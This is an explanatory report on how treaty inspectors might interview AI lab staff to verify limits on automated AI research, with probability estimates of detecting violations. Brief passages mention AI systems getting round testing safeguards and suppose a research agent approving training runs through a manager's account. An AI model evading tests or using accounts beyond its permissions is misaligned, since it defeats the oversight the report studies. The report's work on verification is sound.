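# Interviewing AI lab researchers during treaty inspections

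## Why a treaty inspection would include interviews

Weapons inspectors count equipment, read records, take samples and sometimes question the people who work at a site. Several groups have proposed doing the same at companies that build advanced AI. Under these proposals, governments would agree to limit the use of AI to improve AI, and foreign or international inspectors would check that each side kept to the limits, partly by asking lab employees what they and their AI systems had been doing. No such treaty exists as of December 2026, so the evidence on how these interviews would go comes mostly from nuclear, chemical and biological inspections.

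### Research agents and what a treaty might forbid

A research agent is an AI system that carries out AI research tasks, such as writing code or running experiments, over many steps with little human direction. An engineer might ask one in the evening to make a model learn from less data, and find in the morning that it has written several versions of the training code, tried each on a small scale and drafted a summary. In automated AI research, such agents do a large share of the work of improving AI systems. The worry is recursive self-improvement, a feedback loop in which better agents build better agents faster than people can check the results. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of AI's growing ability to build its successors. He runs Anthropic, one of the companies where this is happening.

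A treaty could ban the research itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, contains a full draft of such a treaty. The draft would restrict any improvement to general-purpose training methods that significantly raised capabilities or drastically cut the computation needed, whether people or AI agents did the research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

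A treaty could also let the research continue but restrict what agents do in it. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, lists limits on how long agents may work unattended, on how much computing power a lab spends running its own models internally, and on high-stakes actions by agents, such as starting training runs or authorising releases.

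As an invented example, a lab with 500 research staff works under a rule of that last kind: no research agent may start a large training run without human approval. A training run is the computation that produces or improves a model, and the treaty would define "large" as some number of arithmetic operations. Scher and colleagues would require official approval above 10<sup>22</sup> operations, which sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips reach in about a week, and would forbid new runs above 10<sup>24</sup>, which would take the same chips two years. The lab's agents may still propose runs, write the code for them and analyse the results.

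### How close such a treaty is

Much of the pressure for limits has come from inside the companies. On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI firms published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement warning that capabilities could soon accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The first thousand or so signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and a later version listed 1,386 names. According to AI Frontiers, OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the message as companies.

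The signatories are the people inspectors would want to question, and they have publicly backed the aim the questions would serve, though they did not ask for inspections or interviews. Their signatures are weak evidence that they would talk frankly to a foreign official about their own employer.

Governments have so far agreed to talk. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). Their text, published in Finland as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), cites AI systems that had recently got round testing safeguards. The same month the United States and China held their first AI dialogue, while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails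 (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). Days later the two countries announced a continuing "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would reportedly meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and the Chinese announcement of the dialogue, and of a channel for reporting incidents, just uses "AI" (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

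Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that the leaders wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side had explained how that would work by 28 November, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). None of these steps restricts automated AI research or lets an inspector into a lab.

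In their *Statement on RSI 2026*, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect (2026) urged states at the UN General Assembly to limit recursive self-improvement. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommended that the US government use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and to prepare verification measures. So far, the closest thing to an inspector inside a lab is a voluntary commitment by Amodei that Anthropic will give a team of outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. He put coordination with authoritarian governments last among his three steps and warned that it would be difficult to verify.

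### From the declaration to the question

An inspection starts from a declaration, in which a state or lab formally tells the inspectorate (the body that sends the inspectors) what it is doing. The invented lab might declare its data centres and chips, the research agents it runs, and every large training run since the last visit, with the name of the person who approved it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two jobs for inspectors. They check that the declared uses of computing power follow the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses, either in a known data centre or in a hidden one.

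The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require continuous verification of any cluster of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s. The methods include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and repeating declared computations to check the declarations. At the invented lab, inspectors would compare the list of runs with the log of the software that assigns jobs to chips, compare both with the electricity used, and look up the approval for each run.

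Suppose the log shows one manager approving forty runs within a minute at two in the morning. She may have reviewed them all the previous afternoon and approved the batch from home. An AI agent may have used her account, with or without her knowledge. Or the lab may have a script that approves every run. The approval record looks the same in each case, but only her own review would satisfy the rule. Fuller computer records might show what happened, if the lab kept them and the inspectors could see them. Otherwise the obvious step is to ask her, and then the colleagues who would have seen the review take place. The case for interviews is even stronger for undeclared work. A second cluster in another city does not appear in any log the lab hands over, but the people who built it and use it know it exists.

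Inspections would also include interviews because the technical alternatives are not ready. Baker and colleagues judged that monitoring built into chips, or attached to them, could probably be circumvented until research on it made substantial progress, while methods that rely on personnel could give some assurance with little preparation. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, rated rules on data-centre computation as unverifiable if states adopted them at once and verifiable after five years of serious effort. Both judgments date from July 2025, and Harack and colleagues chose pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, so verification may be possible sooner. But a treaty signed in the next year or two would have to rely heavily on people.

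### Asking, volunteering and spying

Interviews are one of several ways to learn from insiders, along with whistleblowing and intelligence collection. The treaty gives inspectors the right to choose whom they interview and what they ask, and the inspected state generally knows that the conversation is happening. A whistleblower is an insider who decides to report a violation and chooses what to tell the inspectorate and when. Ideally, the employer never finds out who it was. Intelligence collection needs nobody's consent. A state recruits sources inside another country's lab, intercepts the lab's messages or breaks into its network.

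Baker and colleagues count whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence as three layers in a six-layer scheme, with each layer meant to give largely independent evidence. The layers fail in different ways. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are, while interviews depend on whether those people can lie without the inspector noticing. Intelligence is more adversarial and harder for third parties to check.

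If four loyal engineers at the invented lab have set up the script that approves everything, there may never be a whistleblower, but an inspector can question one of them and compare the answer with the logs. A frightened junior colleague who has noticed the script might deny everything in an interview that her manager knows about, then write to the inspectorate a month later. An intelligence agency that has intercepted a message about the script might be unable to show it to anyone without revealing how it got it, but could still suggest to the inspectors whom to question.

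### What four proposals provide

None of the main proposals discusses interviews at length. Baker and colleagues say the most about how interviews might work as evidence. They write that interviews could expose any kind of violation, through inconsistencies between what people say or perhaps through better lie-detection technology, though they warn that such technology is open to abuse. They consider interviews fairly simple and note that there are precedents, but call their effectiveness unclear. They based this judgment on the literature and 18 conversations with experts, and had no trial of such interviews to draw on.

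Harack and colleagues prefer to regulate AI development using hardware, combining special-purpose verification devices in data centres with a data centre that both sides have checked and can use for confidential computations. They also cover human inspectors and access to personnel, but only in about two pages and two short appendices of a report of more than 160 pages. They devote a section to whether digital verification needs humans in the loop.

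At the other extreme is the "whole-lab inspection" proposed in an AI Frontiers essay. American and Chinese inspectors would get broad physical access to each other's leading labs and could read, but not alter, company messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. They could also question employees about their work, as inspectors do at banks and nuclear power plants. The essay gives questioning only one sentence, but it says most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors with access to all these records would need fewer interviews, though they would still want to ask what happened outside the recorded systems.

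The importance of interviews depends partly on what else a state lets inspectors see. The essay argues that inspection would add little to the risk of losing trade secrets, because rivals can already steal them. A government that rejects this argument would let inspectors see less of the records, so the inspection would rely more on what staff say.

Only Scher and colleagues have written interviews into treaty language. Under Article IX of their draft, each state creates or empowers a domestic agency to keep in touch with researchers near the restricted topics, penalise violations and receive reports of accidental discoveries. Paragraph 2 covers international checking and lists interviews first among the possible methods. The United States and China interview researchers who used to work on restricted topics or now work in adjacent areas, and a Research Controls division within the treaty's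 technical body coordinates this work. The interviews "may be overseen by the researcher's home state to ensure no misconduct". The list also includes tracking where such researchers work and placing American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organisations. The findings go to the treaty's Executive Council, in reports that keep as much sensitive information confidential as possible.

This provision is weaker than it first looks, because the article says only that verification "could include" these methods and places no duty on a researcher to answer. Its wording covers researchers but not the invented lab's data-centre technicians, security staff or executives, although the list is open-ended. Oversight by the home state could protect an American researcher from pressure or recruitment by a Chinese official, but it could also put a minder in the room, meaning a government or company representative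 who watches the person answering.

The number of researchers is small enough to make interviews practical. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies together have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to the most advanced work. The hypothetical lab would employ 500 researchers. Five teams of inspectors, each holding five interviews a day, could interview all of them in four working weeks.

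The questions inspectors would ask are less settled, because the draft dates from 2025, when its drafters did not think existing AI systems were obviously capable of substantially advancing the field just by running. They concentrated instead on stopping people from doing forbidden research and training forbidden models. They noted that it is much harder to check what an existing model is being used for than whether someone is training a new one, and a rule about research agents requires the harder check. An inspector at the invented lab has to ask people about their own work and also about work they handed to a machine and may not have watched.

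## What lab staff could say about research agents

Inspectors would also have reason to question staff other than the 500 researchers at the invented lab. A data-centre electrician who has never used a research agent may know about a second cluster that most of the researchers don't know exists. But the electrician could not tell an inspector whether the manager who approved forty runs at two in the morning had read any of the proposals.

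### Who sees what

Baker and colleagues list the employees who would have information about three types of violation: a false declaration about a declared project, undeclared work on a known cluster of chips, and an undeclared cluster. Their list covers large-scale computing in general and does not mention research agents. The last column of the table below extends it to the invented lab.

| Staff | Violations they could know about | What they would see at the invented lab |
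|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | All three types, if they work on the project or on another one altered to hide it | What they asked agents to do, how long the agents ran before anyone looked, whether anyone read the results |
| Infrastructure engineers | Undeclared clusters they helped to design or set up; tampering with monitoring devices | Whether an agent has permission to start a run by itself, whether a script approves runs |
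| Compute managers | Undeclared work on known clusters | How much computing power agents use, which jobs have no person's name on them |
| Security staff | Undeclared clusters they guard | Who enters the building; for computer security staff, which accounts agents use |
| Data-centre staff and suppliers | Undeclared clusters | Chips, cooling and power supplies at each site, but little about agents |
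| Finance, procurement and legal staff | Undeclared clusters | Payments for chips, electricity or rented computing power that the declaration leaves out |
| Executives and managers | All three types, if they discussed, ordered or coordinated the violation | What they told staff about approvals, which projects they kept off the declaration |

An undeclared cluster has the most potential witnesses, from guards to accountants. A false declaration about a declared project may be visible only to the people who work on the project, those who ordered the deception and anyone who tampers with the monitoring. The script that approves every run is an example of such a false declaration. The lab has declared the chips and the runs, and only the claim that a person approved the runs is false. The four engineers who set up the script might be the only witnesses.

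Employees who know of no violation can still help. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors ask an employee to check the parts of the declaration that concern her own work, or to give information that should match it. If the declaration says her project used 2,000 chips in March and she remembers waiting in a queue for 200, she has found a discrepancy, even if she can't explain it. The lab could load the declaration onto a single computer, and an inspector and a lab representative would supervise while she read it, but neither could see the screen. This would keep the inspector from seeing confidential information and make it harder for her employer to intimidate her.

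### What to ask about agents

At the invented lab, an inspector would mainly want to know:

- Who approves agents' training runs, and what that person looks at first. The software matters here as well as the rule. As Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out, a company may let its internal AI systems launch training runs, change experimental code and call on other AI systems. If an agent can start a run without waiting for approval, an infrastructure engineer should know.
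- How long agents work before a person looks at what they have done.
- What share of the lab's computing power goes to agents. The compute manager is the person to ask, preferably with the scheduling records open.
- Which projects have no human lead. The declaration will probably name somebody for each project, so the better question is who chose the last few experiments.
- Which approvals are formalities. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, the company reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck because staff now produce so much of it. A version of Claude, its AI model, also reads each proposed change before it goes in. A manager with a similar backlog of training runs might approve them unread, or let an agent do the reading. The number she turned down last month would be more informative than the lab's written policy.

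Computer records would be a better source than staff for some of these questions, especially those about hours and computing power. But records rarely include the reason for a decision. The script's code could be identical whether it was a lazy fix from before the treaty that everyone forgot to remove or the engineers wrote it to get round the rule. Informal practices also leave few traces. For example, half the team may know the manager's password, or she may have told people over lunch that she would approve anything below a certain size. Inspectors may learn of a project left off the declaration, like the second cluster, only if somebody mentions it.

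The reports AI companies already owe regulators would not help inspectors much. Kwon and Casper found that, as of January 2026, California required quarterly summaries of internal use and confidential summaries of risk, without the underlying test data, and had no independent way to verify them. A proposed federal law would have let regulators request code, data and the models themselves, but only if they already knew which companies to investigate. Companies can also alter their internal systems continuously and connect them to one another, so a truthful description of a research agent can soon go out of date. The engineer who connected the systems could explain how they work now.

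### What staff have already told researchers and employers

Academics and employers have already asked lab staff some related questions. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025. Seven worked at the leading AI companies, four had left them, nine were academics, and the others came from the wider industry and nonprofits. Only about one in seven of the 182 people invited agreed to take part. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and followed 14 core questions. The interviewers promised anonymity, let people skip questions and offered to show them their quotes before publication.

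Twenty of the 25 participants named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. Views were more divided on whether labs would release models that could do AI research. Of the 20 people who clearly addressed this, half expected the models to stay internal, a fifth expected a public release, and the others thought it would depend. The counts are rough because Field grouped the answers into themes without a second coder, and the team used Claude to sort people's positions for the charts.

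Most of the questions were about what participants expected to happen, which is of limited use to an inspector. The closest to an inspection question was whether participants and their colleagues regularly talked about automated research. All the participants from the leading companies reported regular internal discussions, while some of the academics said their colleagues hardly considered the subject. So some staff will describe what goes on at work if they trust the promise of anonymity and nobody is accusing them of anything. However, these participants were volunteers, and one company researcher predicted that verifying limits on automated research would be "a nightmare".

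Anthropic has asked its own staff more practical questions. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, December 2025) draws on an August survey of 132 engineers and researchers, interviews with 53 of them, and 200,000 transcripts from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On average, staff said they used Claude in 59% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive. More than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work. The company noted that respondents may have understood the phrase differently, with some counting only tasks that needed no checking and others including those that needed a light check.

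In the interviews, people said they delegated tasks that were easy to check, boring or unimportant, and mostly kept design decisions for themselves. One researcher described running many copies of Claude at once to try different approaches to the same problem. The transcripts provided figures that staff could hardly have recalled. The longest chain of actions Claude Code took without human input in each transcript averaged 9.8 actions in February 2025 and 21.2 in August.

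The kinds of coding task that Anthropic's staff said they used Claude for roughly matched those in the transcripts. This is one of the few available checks of lab employees' accounts against records, and it is encouraging, although it concerns broad categories of harmless work. The conditions were also quite different from those of a confidential interview. The first item on the questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, is the respondent's name, and a later item is the percentage of their work that involved AI twelve months earlier. Anthropic warned that staff might have exaggerated Claude's benefits because their employer could identify them, and that they might have misremembered the previous year.

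In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that as of May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted, and that in the second quarter the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as without any AI. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower.

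The same publication quotes individual employees. One said they had not written any code for about five months. Another said that Claude had finished a piece of work over one or two days "with pretty minimal help from me". Remarks like these could be more useful to an inspector than the fourfold estimate because each describes what somebody did during a particular period. The inspector could look for the matching sessions in the logs and ask what the minimal help consisted of.

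### How honest answers go wrong

People can be badly wrong about how much AI speeds them up, even when they have no reason to mislead anyone. The best-known evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. The tasks took two hours on average, and each was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI use. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

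That slowdown is probably out of date. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. In February, METR (2026) reported that tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). METR considered these figures unreliable and thought the true speed-up was likely to be larger, because developers increasingly refused to take part if it meant doing some of their work without AI. Time had also become harder to measure, because some developers worked on something else while the agent was busy and could not easily say how long a task had taken.

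METR learned about much of this by asking developers. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The timing data could not have revealed this, because it did not cover tasks that developers never submitted. Developers as a group had judged poorly how much time AI saved, but they could describe how they had chosen their tasks, and their answers changed how METR interpreted its data.

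In May, METR (2026) published a survey of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and managers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Three differently worded questions about the value of the work produced lower medians, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR had designed two of these questions to get roughly equivalent answers, but they did not. By far the most common fault in the data was that respondents divided their working time into parts that added up to at least 150%. Inspectors who ask what share of a team's work agents do may get similarly unreliable answers.

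Seven people in the survey claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more of the questions. METR could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR leaned towards thinking that its staff knew about the earlier trial and had corrected for it, but they may have corrected too far, or their work may have been different. The sample was also far from representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

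There is a problem of definition as well, which better memories would not solve. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, tried to work out what eight times as much code means for research. Suppose that a researcher spent a share β of her time on coding before AI arrived, that her code output has since risen by a factor M, and that AI has not helped with anything else. In a standard economic model, her total output then rises by

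U = M<sup>β</sup> = 8<sup>0.5</sup> ≈ 2.8

if coding used to take half her time. The result hardly changes if coding and her other work are somewhat easier or harder to substitute for each other. It changes more if AI writes longer code for the same job. With code 1.83 times as long, which Kwa calls a sketchy estimate, the eightfold increase becomes 4.4-fold. In a version of the model where AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the researcher's output then rises only 1.8 to 2.1 times.

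The lab's overall progress also depends on its computing power. Using a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, Kwa estimates that a 2.8-fold rise in researchers' output would make progress about 1.8 times as fast. This would fit Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI had accelerated its overall progress by "well short of" a factor of two. Others at METR disagree with some of Kwa's assumptions. Even so, an honest Anthropic employee could have told an inspector in mid-2026 that AI had made the work eight times, four times, nearly three times or less than twice as fast, depending on how she understood the question.

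Staff can also be unsure about rules and approvals. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (Verì, 2026) describes 98 interviews across eleven teams at a software company between July and September 2026. One employee conducted all of them by video call and took notes instead of recording them. Of the 65 people who answered a standard questionnaire, 59 either knew of no company policy on AI or were unclear about its details, including 31 of the 36 most frequent users. Ten people also answered a question about how much control humans had over agents' actions. One reported unsupervised action, three said agents needed approval, two answered no, and four were unsure.

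Another version of the questionnaire asked whether the agent could take actions, such as editing files or running commands, and 32 of 33 people selected at least one. Verì notes that this does not establish whether they had ever used the ability, or how closely anyone supervised it. The respondents worked at one software company, not an AI lab, and employees at a lab under treaty inspection would presumably be trained on the rules. Still, an inspector should find out whether a witness knows the approval rule before treating her answer as evidence that people follow it.

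### Questions staff can answer

Staff will probably answer best when asked about particular events they took part in. An inspector could show the manager the list of forty runs and ask which proposals she opened, when, and whether she turned down any others that week. If asked only whether agents need approval, she might repeat the policy or guess. An engineer could explain what he asked an agent to do on Monday, when he next looked at its work and what he changed. Asking soon afterwards would help, given how unsure Anthropic was about its staff's recollections of the previous year.

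The evidence for this preference is indirect, because none of these studies compared what people said about individual approvals with a log of those approvals. The main advantage of answers about individual approvals is that inspectors can check them. If a researcher claims to have read a proposal on Monday afternoon, the document's access history may show whether that is true, and a colleague may remember the discussion. Inspectors have no similar record for checking an estimate of what the team would have achieved without AI.

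Inspectors should start from records for amounts such as working hours and shares of computing power, and ask staff to explain anything odd. But if a treaty limited how much agents may speed up research, inspectors would need someone to estimate the speed-up. METR recommends defining the quantity carefully and asking managers or productivity specialists instead of individual staff, but its advice is for companies that want to track their own progress. In an inspection, the managers best placed to estimate the speed-up would also be among the people with the most to lose from an accurate answer.

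## What lab staff would not know

Most of the 500 researchers at the invented lab have never heard of the script that approves training runs, so they could answer every question fully and truthfully without an inspector learning about it. A lab can limit knowledge of a violation to a small group, and research agents reduce the number of people needed to commit one.

### Secrecy between teams

Compartmentalization means dividing work so that each person knows only what their own job requires. Weapons programmes and intelligence agencies depend on it, and at least one AI company has adopted a version for commercial reasons. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) summarises a Financial Times story, based on unnamed people close to OpenAI, about a system called "tenting". Only staff admitted to a project could see its code and data or join conversations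 about it. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security to prevent rivals from copying*, which covers the same story, gives the example of o1, then a new model codenamed Strawberry. People working on it could discuss it only with colleagues who had clearance.

OpenAI was trying to stop rivals, particularly Chinese ones, from copying its models, and neither article suggests that it wanted to hide anything from a regulator. But an inspector at such a lab would meet many people who honestly did not know what the next team was doing, and would find it hard to tell from the outside whether a tent protected a trade secret or hid a forbidden project.

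According to SiliconANGLE, tenting also made collaboration between teams harder and slowed development. One source said that at first "you either had everything or nothing". Staff later got access to more of what they needed. A lab hiding a violation would face the same pressure to let more people in.

Both articles describe one company in mid-2025, and big secrets do get out of AI labs. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who thought the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. This is some evidence that labs can't keep their staff quiet. However, a script that four engineers wrote to skip an approval step is easier to hide from colleagues than a powerful new model, and not alarming enough to talk about.

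### How many people a large project needs

AI companies often list the people who contributed to a model. These lists give a rough idea of how many people could know about a large project. Baker and colleagues counted the names for GPT-4, Llama 3 and the first Gemini models. The other counts come from Scher and colleagues, who used them to estimate the size of the workforce.

| Model | Contributors listed | Of whom "core" |
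|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 287 | 85 |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 1,254 | 712 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 529 | 222 |
| Gemini 1.5 (Google) | 1,135 | not counted |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 470 | not counted |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 199 | not counted |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 177 | not counted |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | 168 | not counted |

These models date from 2023 to 2025, so the counts are already out of date, and they are not very precise. Scher and colleagues counted 559 contributors to Llama 3, 30 more than in the table. Companies also define "contributor" differently. The GPT-4 figure leaves out Microsoft, which helped with infrastructure, and the lists probably omit most of the people who build data centres or supply equipment.

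The number of people a project needs may be smaller. David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) estimates that the whole field has thousands or tens of thousands of researchers relevant to frontier development.

Another weakness of these figures is that they show who worked on a model, while an inspector needs to know who would recognise a violation. Two hundred people could train a model that the treaty forbids, each assuming that somebody else had declared it and obtained permission. This is a good reason to show employees the parts of the declaration they can check.

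### The Oxford objection

In their Oxford report, Harack and colleagues doubt that interviews would work when the stakes are high. An interview is useful only if the person knows something relevant and wants to reveal it, and they argue that a state can usually prevent both. It can keep witnesses to a violation away from inspectors and give sensitive work only to people it trusts. A treaty obligation to tell the truth would give inspectors little reason to believe staff.

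The state also could not easily prove that it was behaving well. It might hand over detailed records of how it recruits and manages its researchers while secretly adding loyalty tests and threats, and it could not use records to prove that no such threats exist. Even constant monitoring of the key staff would not prove that they were the only people capable of breaking the rules. Harack and colleagues think it is much easier to account for all the advanced AI chips in a country than for everyone who might know a particular fact.

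They also argue that states with a lot to hide would never agree to a strong right to interview, because someone under questioning might accidentally reveal a military or industrial secret. They are much more positive about interviews when less is at stake, and think that interviewing people across an organisation could give inspectors fairly high certainty. They expect a state to make extraordinary efforts to deceive inspectors only if it has an unusually strong reason to.

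The objection is strongest for a secret government project and harder to assess for a commercial lab. A government could not easily make 500 existing employees loyal, since the lab hired them for their skills and some will leave for competitors. But it could select and vet twenty of them and move the forbidden work to another building.

### More lies need more people

The best answer to this objection is in the report by Baker and colleagues, though it is not presented as a reply. Large AI projects typically involve hundreds of people, and all of them would have to keep quiet or lie convincingly. If inspectors also use technical checks, the state needs more accomplices to defeat those. The Oxford report, which shares an author with this one (Miles Brundage), refers readers to it for a detailed treatment.

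A state that wants its chips to misreport what they are computing might need specialists to find or design a flaw in the hardware, technicians to tamper with machines, or somebody at the factory to substitute an altered chip design. An interviewee with hardware manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that many people at the manufacturer would normally know about a change to an existing design, because it goes through several layers of approval and leaves a paper trail. The specialists are also few enough that inspectors might be able to speak to most of them. One academic estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students, and only a handful of groups that are very good at finding flaws.

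Keeping witnesses away from inspectors would be risky as well. If the lab sent impostors or an incomplete team, anyone it did send could reveal the deception. Inspectors could also check the team against publications and social media, and test whether each person knew what someone in that job should know.

Baker and colleagues concede that a state might still hide a violation by using a small, well-vetted and closely watched group. But loyalty is hard to predict. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) examined a random sample from public lists of notable whistleblowers and found that at least 87% had reported wrongdoing for apparently moral reasons. Vetting may therefore miss people who later come to object on moral grounds. The sample includes only people who spoke up, so it cannot show how many others knew of wrongdoing and stayed silent.

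The reply is convincing for a large undeclared training project, which needs researchers, chips, electricity and probably some way of fooling the monitoring equipment. It is weak for the script at the invented lab, because the four engineers have no technical check to defeat and need no one else's help, except perhaps their manager's.

### The chance of reaching someone who knows

A simple calculation shows how much the size of the group matters. Suppose inspectors choose n people at random from a staff list of N, of whom k know about the violation. Each person who knows has a probability r of revealing it if interviewed, whether by admitting it or through a contradiction that the inspector notices. The chance that the interviews expose the violation is then about

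P = 1 − (1 − rk/N)<sup>n</sup>

With 500 staff and 20 interviews, this gives the first two rows of the table. Setting r to 1 gives the chance of interviewing at least one person who knows.

| Who knows, and whom inspectors interview | Chance of reaching at least one | Chance of exposure if each reveals it one time in five |
|---|---|---|
| 50 know; 20 of the 500 staff, at random | 88% | 33% |
| 5 know; 20 of the 500 staff, at random | 18% | 4% |
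| 5 know, all in one team of 40; 20 of that team, at random | 98% | 41% |
| 5 know; all 500 staff | 100% | 67% |

The formula allows the same person to be drawn twice. Correcting this adds less than one percentage point to the figures in the first two rows. The correction is larger for the team of 40, so that row uses the exact calculation.

When only five people know about a violation, 20 random interviews are close to useless. Inspectors would need about 225 interviews to have a 95% chance of interviewing at least one of the five. Even interviewing everyone would miss the violation a third of the time.

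Choosing the right team helps far more than adding interviews. At the invented lab, the inspectors might notice the forty approvals made within a minute and ask who maintains the software that assigns jobs to chips. If all five people who know about the script are on that 40-person team, 20 interviews there have a 41% chance of exposing it, ten times the chance with random selection. If the inspectors have only a 50% chance of picking the right team, the overall chance is still about 20%. It is therefore worth preparing carefully to choose interviewees, but inspectors who always follow the obvious lead will never question anyone the lab has kept out of the logs.

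All these figures depend on generous assumptions. The one-in-five chance is invented, and a well-prepared engineer might be less likely to slip. The calculation also assumes that each person's silence is independent of everyone else's. If they have all rehearsed the same story, it may either hold up or fail for all of them together. With a one-in-five chance that it fails, the 33% in the first row drops to 18%, and interviewing all 500 staff exposes the five only 20% of the time.

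The most doubtful assumption is that the people who know are on the inspectors' list. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) traces 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the companies that own them. According to the paper, much of the remainder is probably traceable too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. It concludes that nobody can fully rule out hidden facilities with computing power equal to 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, though one of the larger size would be difficult to conceal. If the staff of such a facility appear on no list the inspectors hold, k is zero and the number of interviews makes no difference.

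### When agents do the work

If a forbidden project used to need 50 people and AI research agents now do the work of 45 of them, the chance of interviewing someone who knows about it falls from 88% to 18% (the first two rows of the table). In 2025, Baker and colleagues expected automation to weaken methods that rely on personnel, but they thought projects would still involve leaders, data-centre staff and people overseeing the AI systems, even if AI could do all the engineering. Scher, writing a year later, warns that once AI is good enough at research, a secret project will no longer need human experts, only computing power.

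Forbidden research may not need much computing power. Scher cites an analysis by Peter Barnett, another contributor to the draft treaty, of the new methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Around half took less computing power to develop than eight H100s provide, which is half the draft treaty's threshold for monitoring a cluster. One engineer with a few AI agents and eight chips could therefore do useful forbidden research unmonitored, and might be the only person who knew about it.

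The engineer would later need a bigger cluster to test the idea properly, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. Inspectors could look for undisclosed methods in the code for training runs on monitored clusters. If they found one, they would have a reason to interview whoever submitted the run, but the research would already have happened by then.

The remaining people may also know less about the work. An executive could give agents a goal and a budget and never learn that they used a forbidden method to reach the goal. Agents are easy to copy and harder to find than researchers, but Scher points out that monitoring them closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. Inspectors could also question the agents, though this has its own difficulties.

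### Keeping people responsible

One remedy is for the treaty to require a named person to answer for each research agent project and each large training run, and to be able to explain to an inspector what the agents did and why the lab allowed it. Inspectors would then rely less on random selection. At the hypothetical lab, they would go straight to the manager who approved the forty runs. If she reveals the truth one time in five, interviewing her is five times as likely to uncover it as 20 random interviews when only five people know.

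Scher's list of 28 possible ways to verify limits on AI research includes a similar proposal. Labs would periodically submit statements, signed by at least five employees from different divisions, that no forbidden research was under way or planned. The proposal is based on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the chief executives and finance chiefs of American companies to personally certify financial reports and sets criminal penalties for false statements. Labs would also keep meeting notes, code changes and records of computing work, which inspectors could request.

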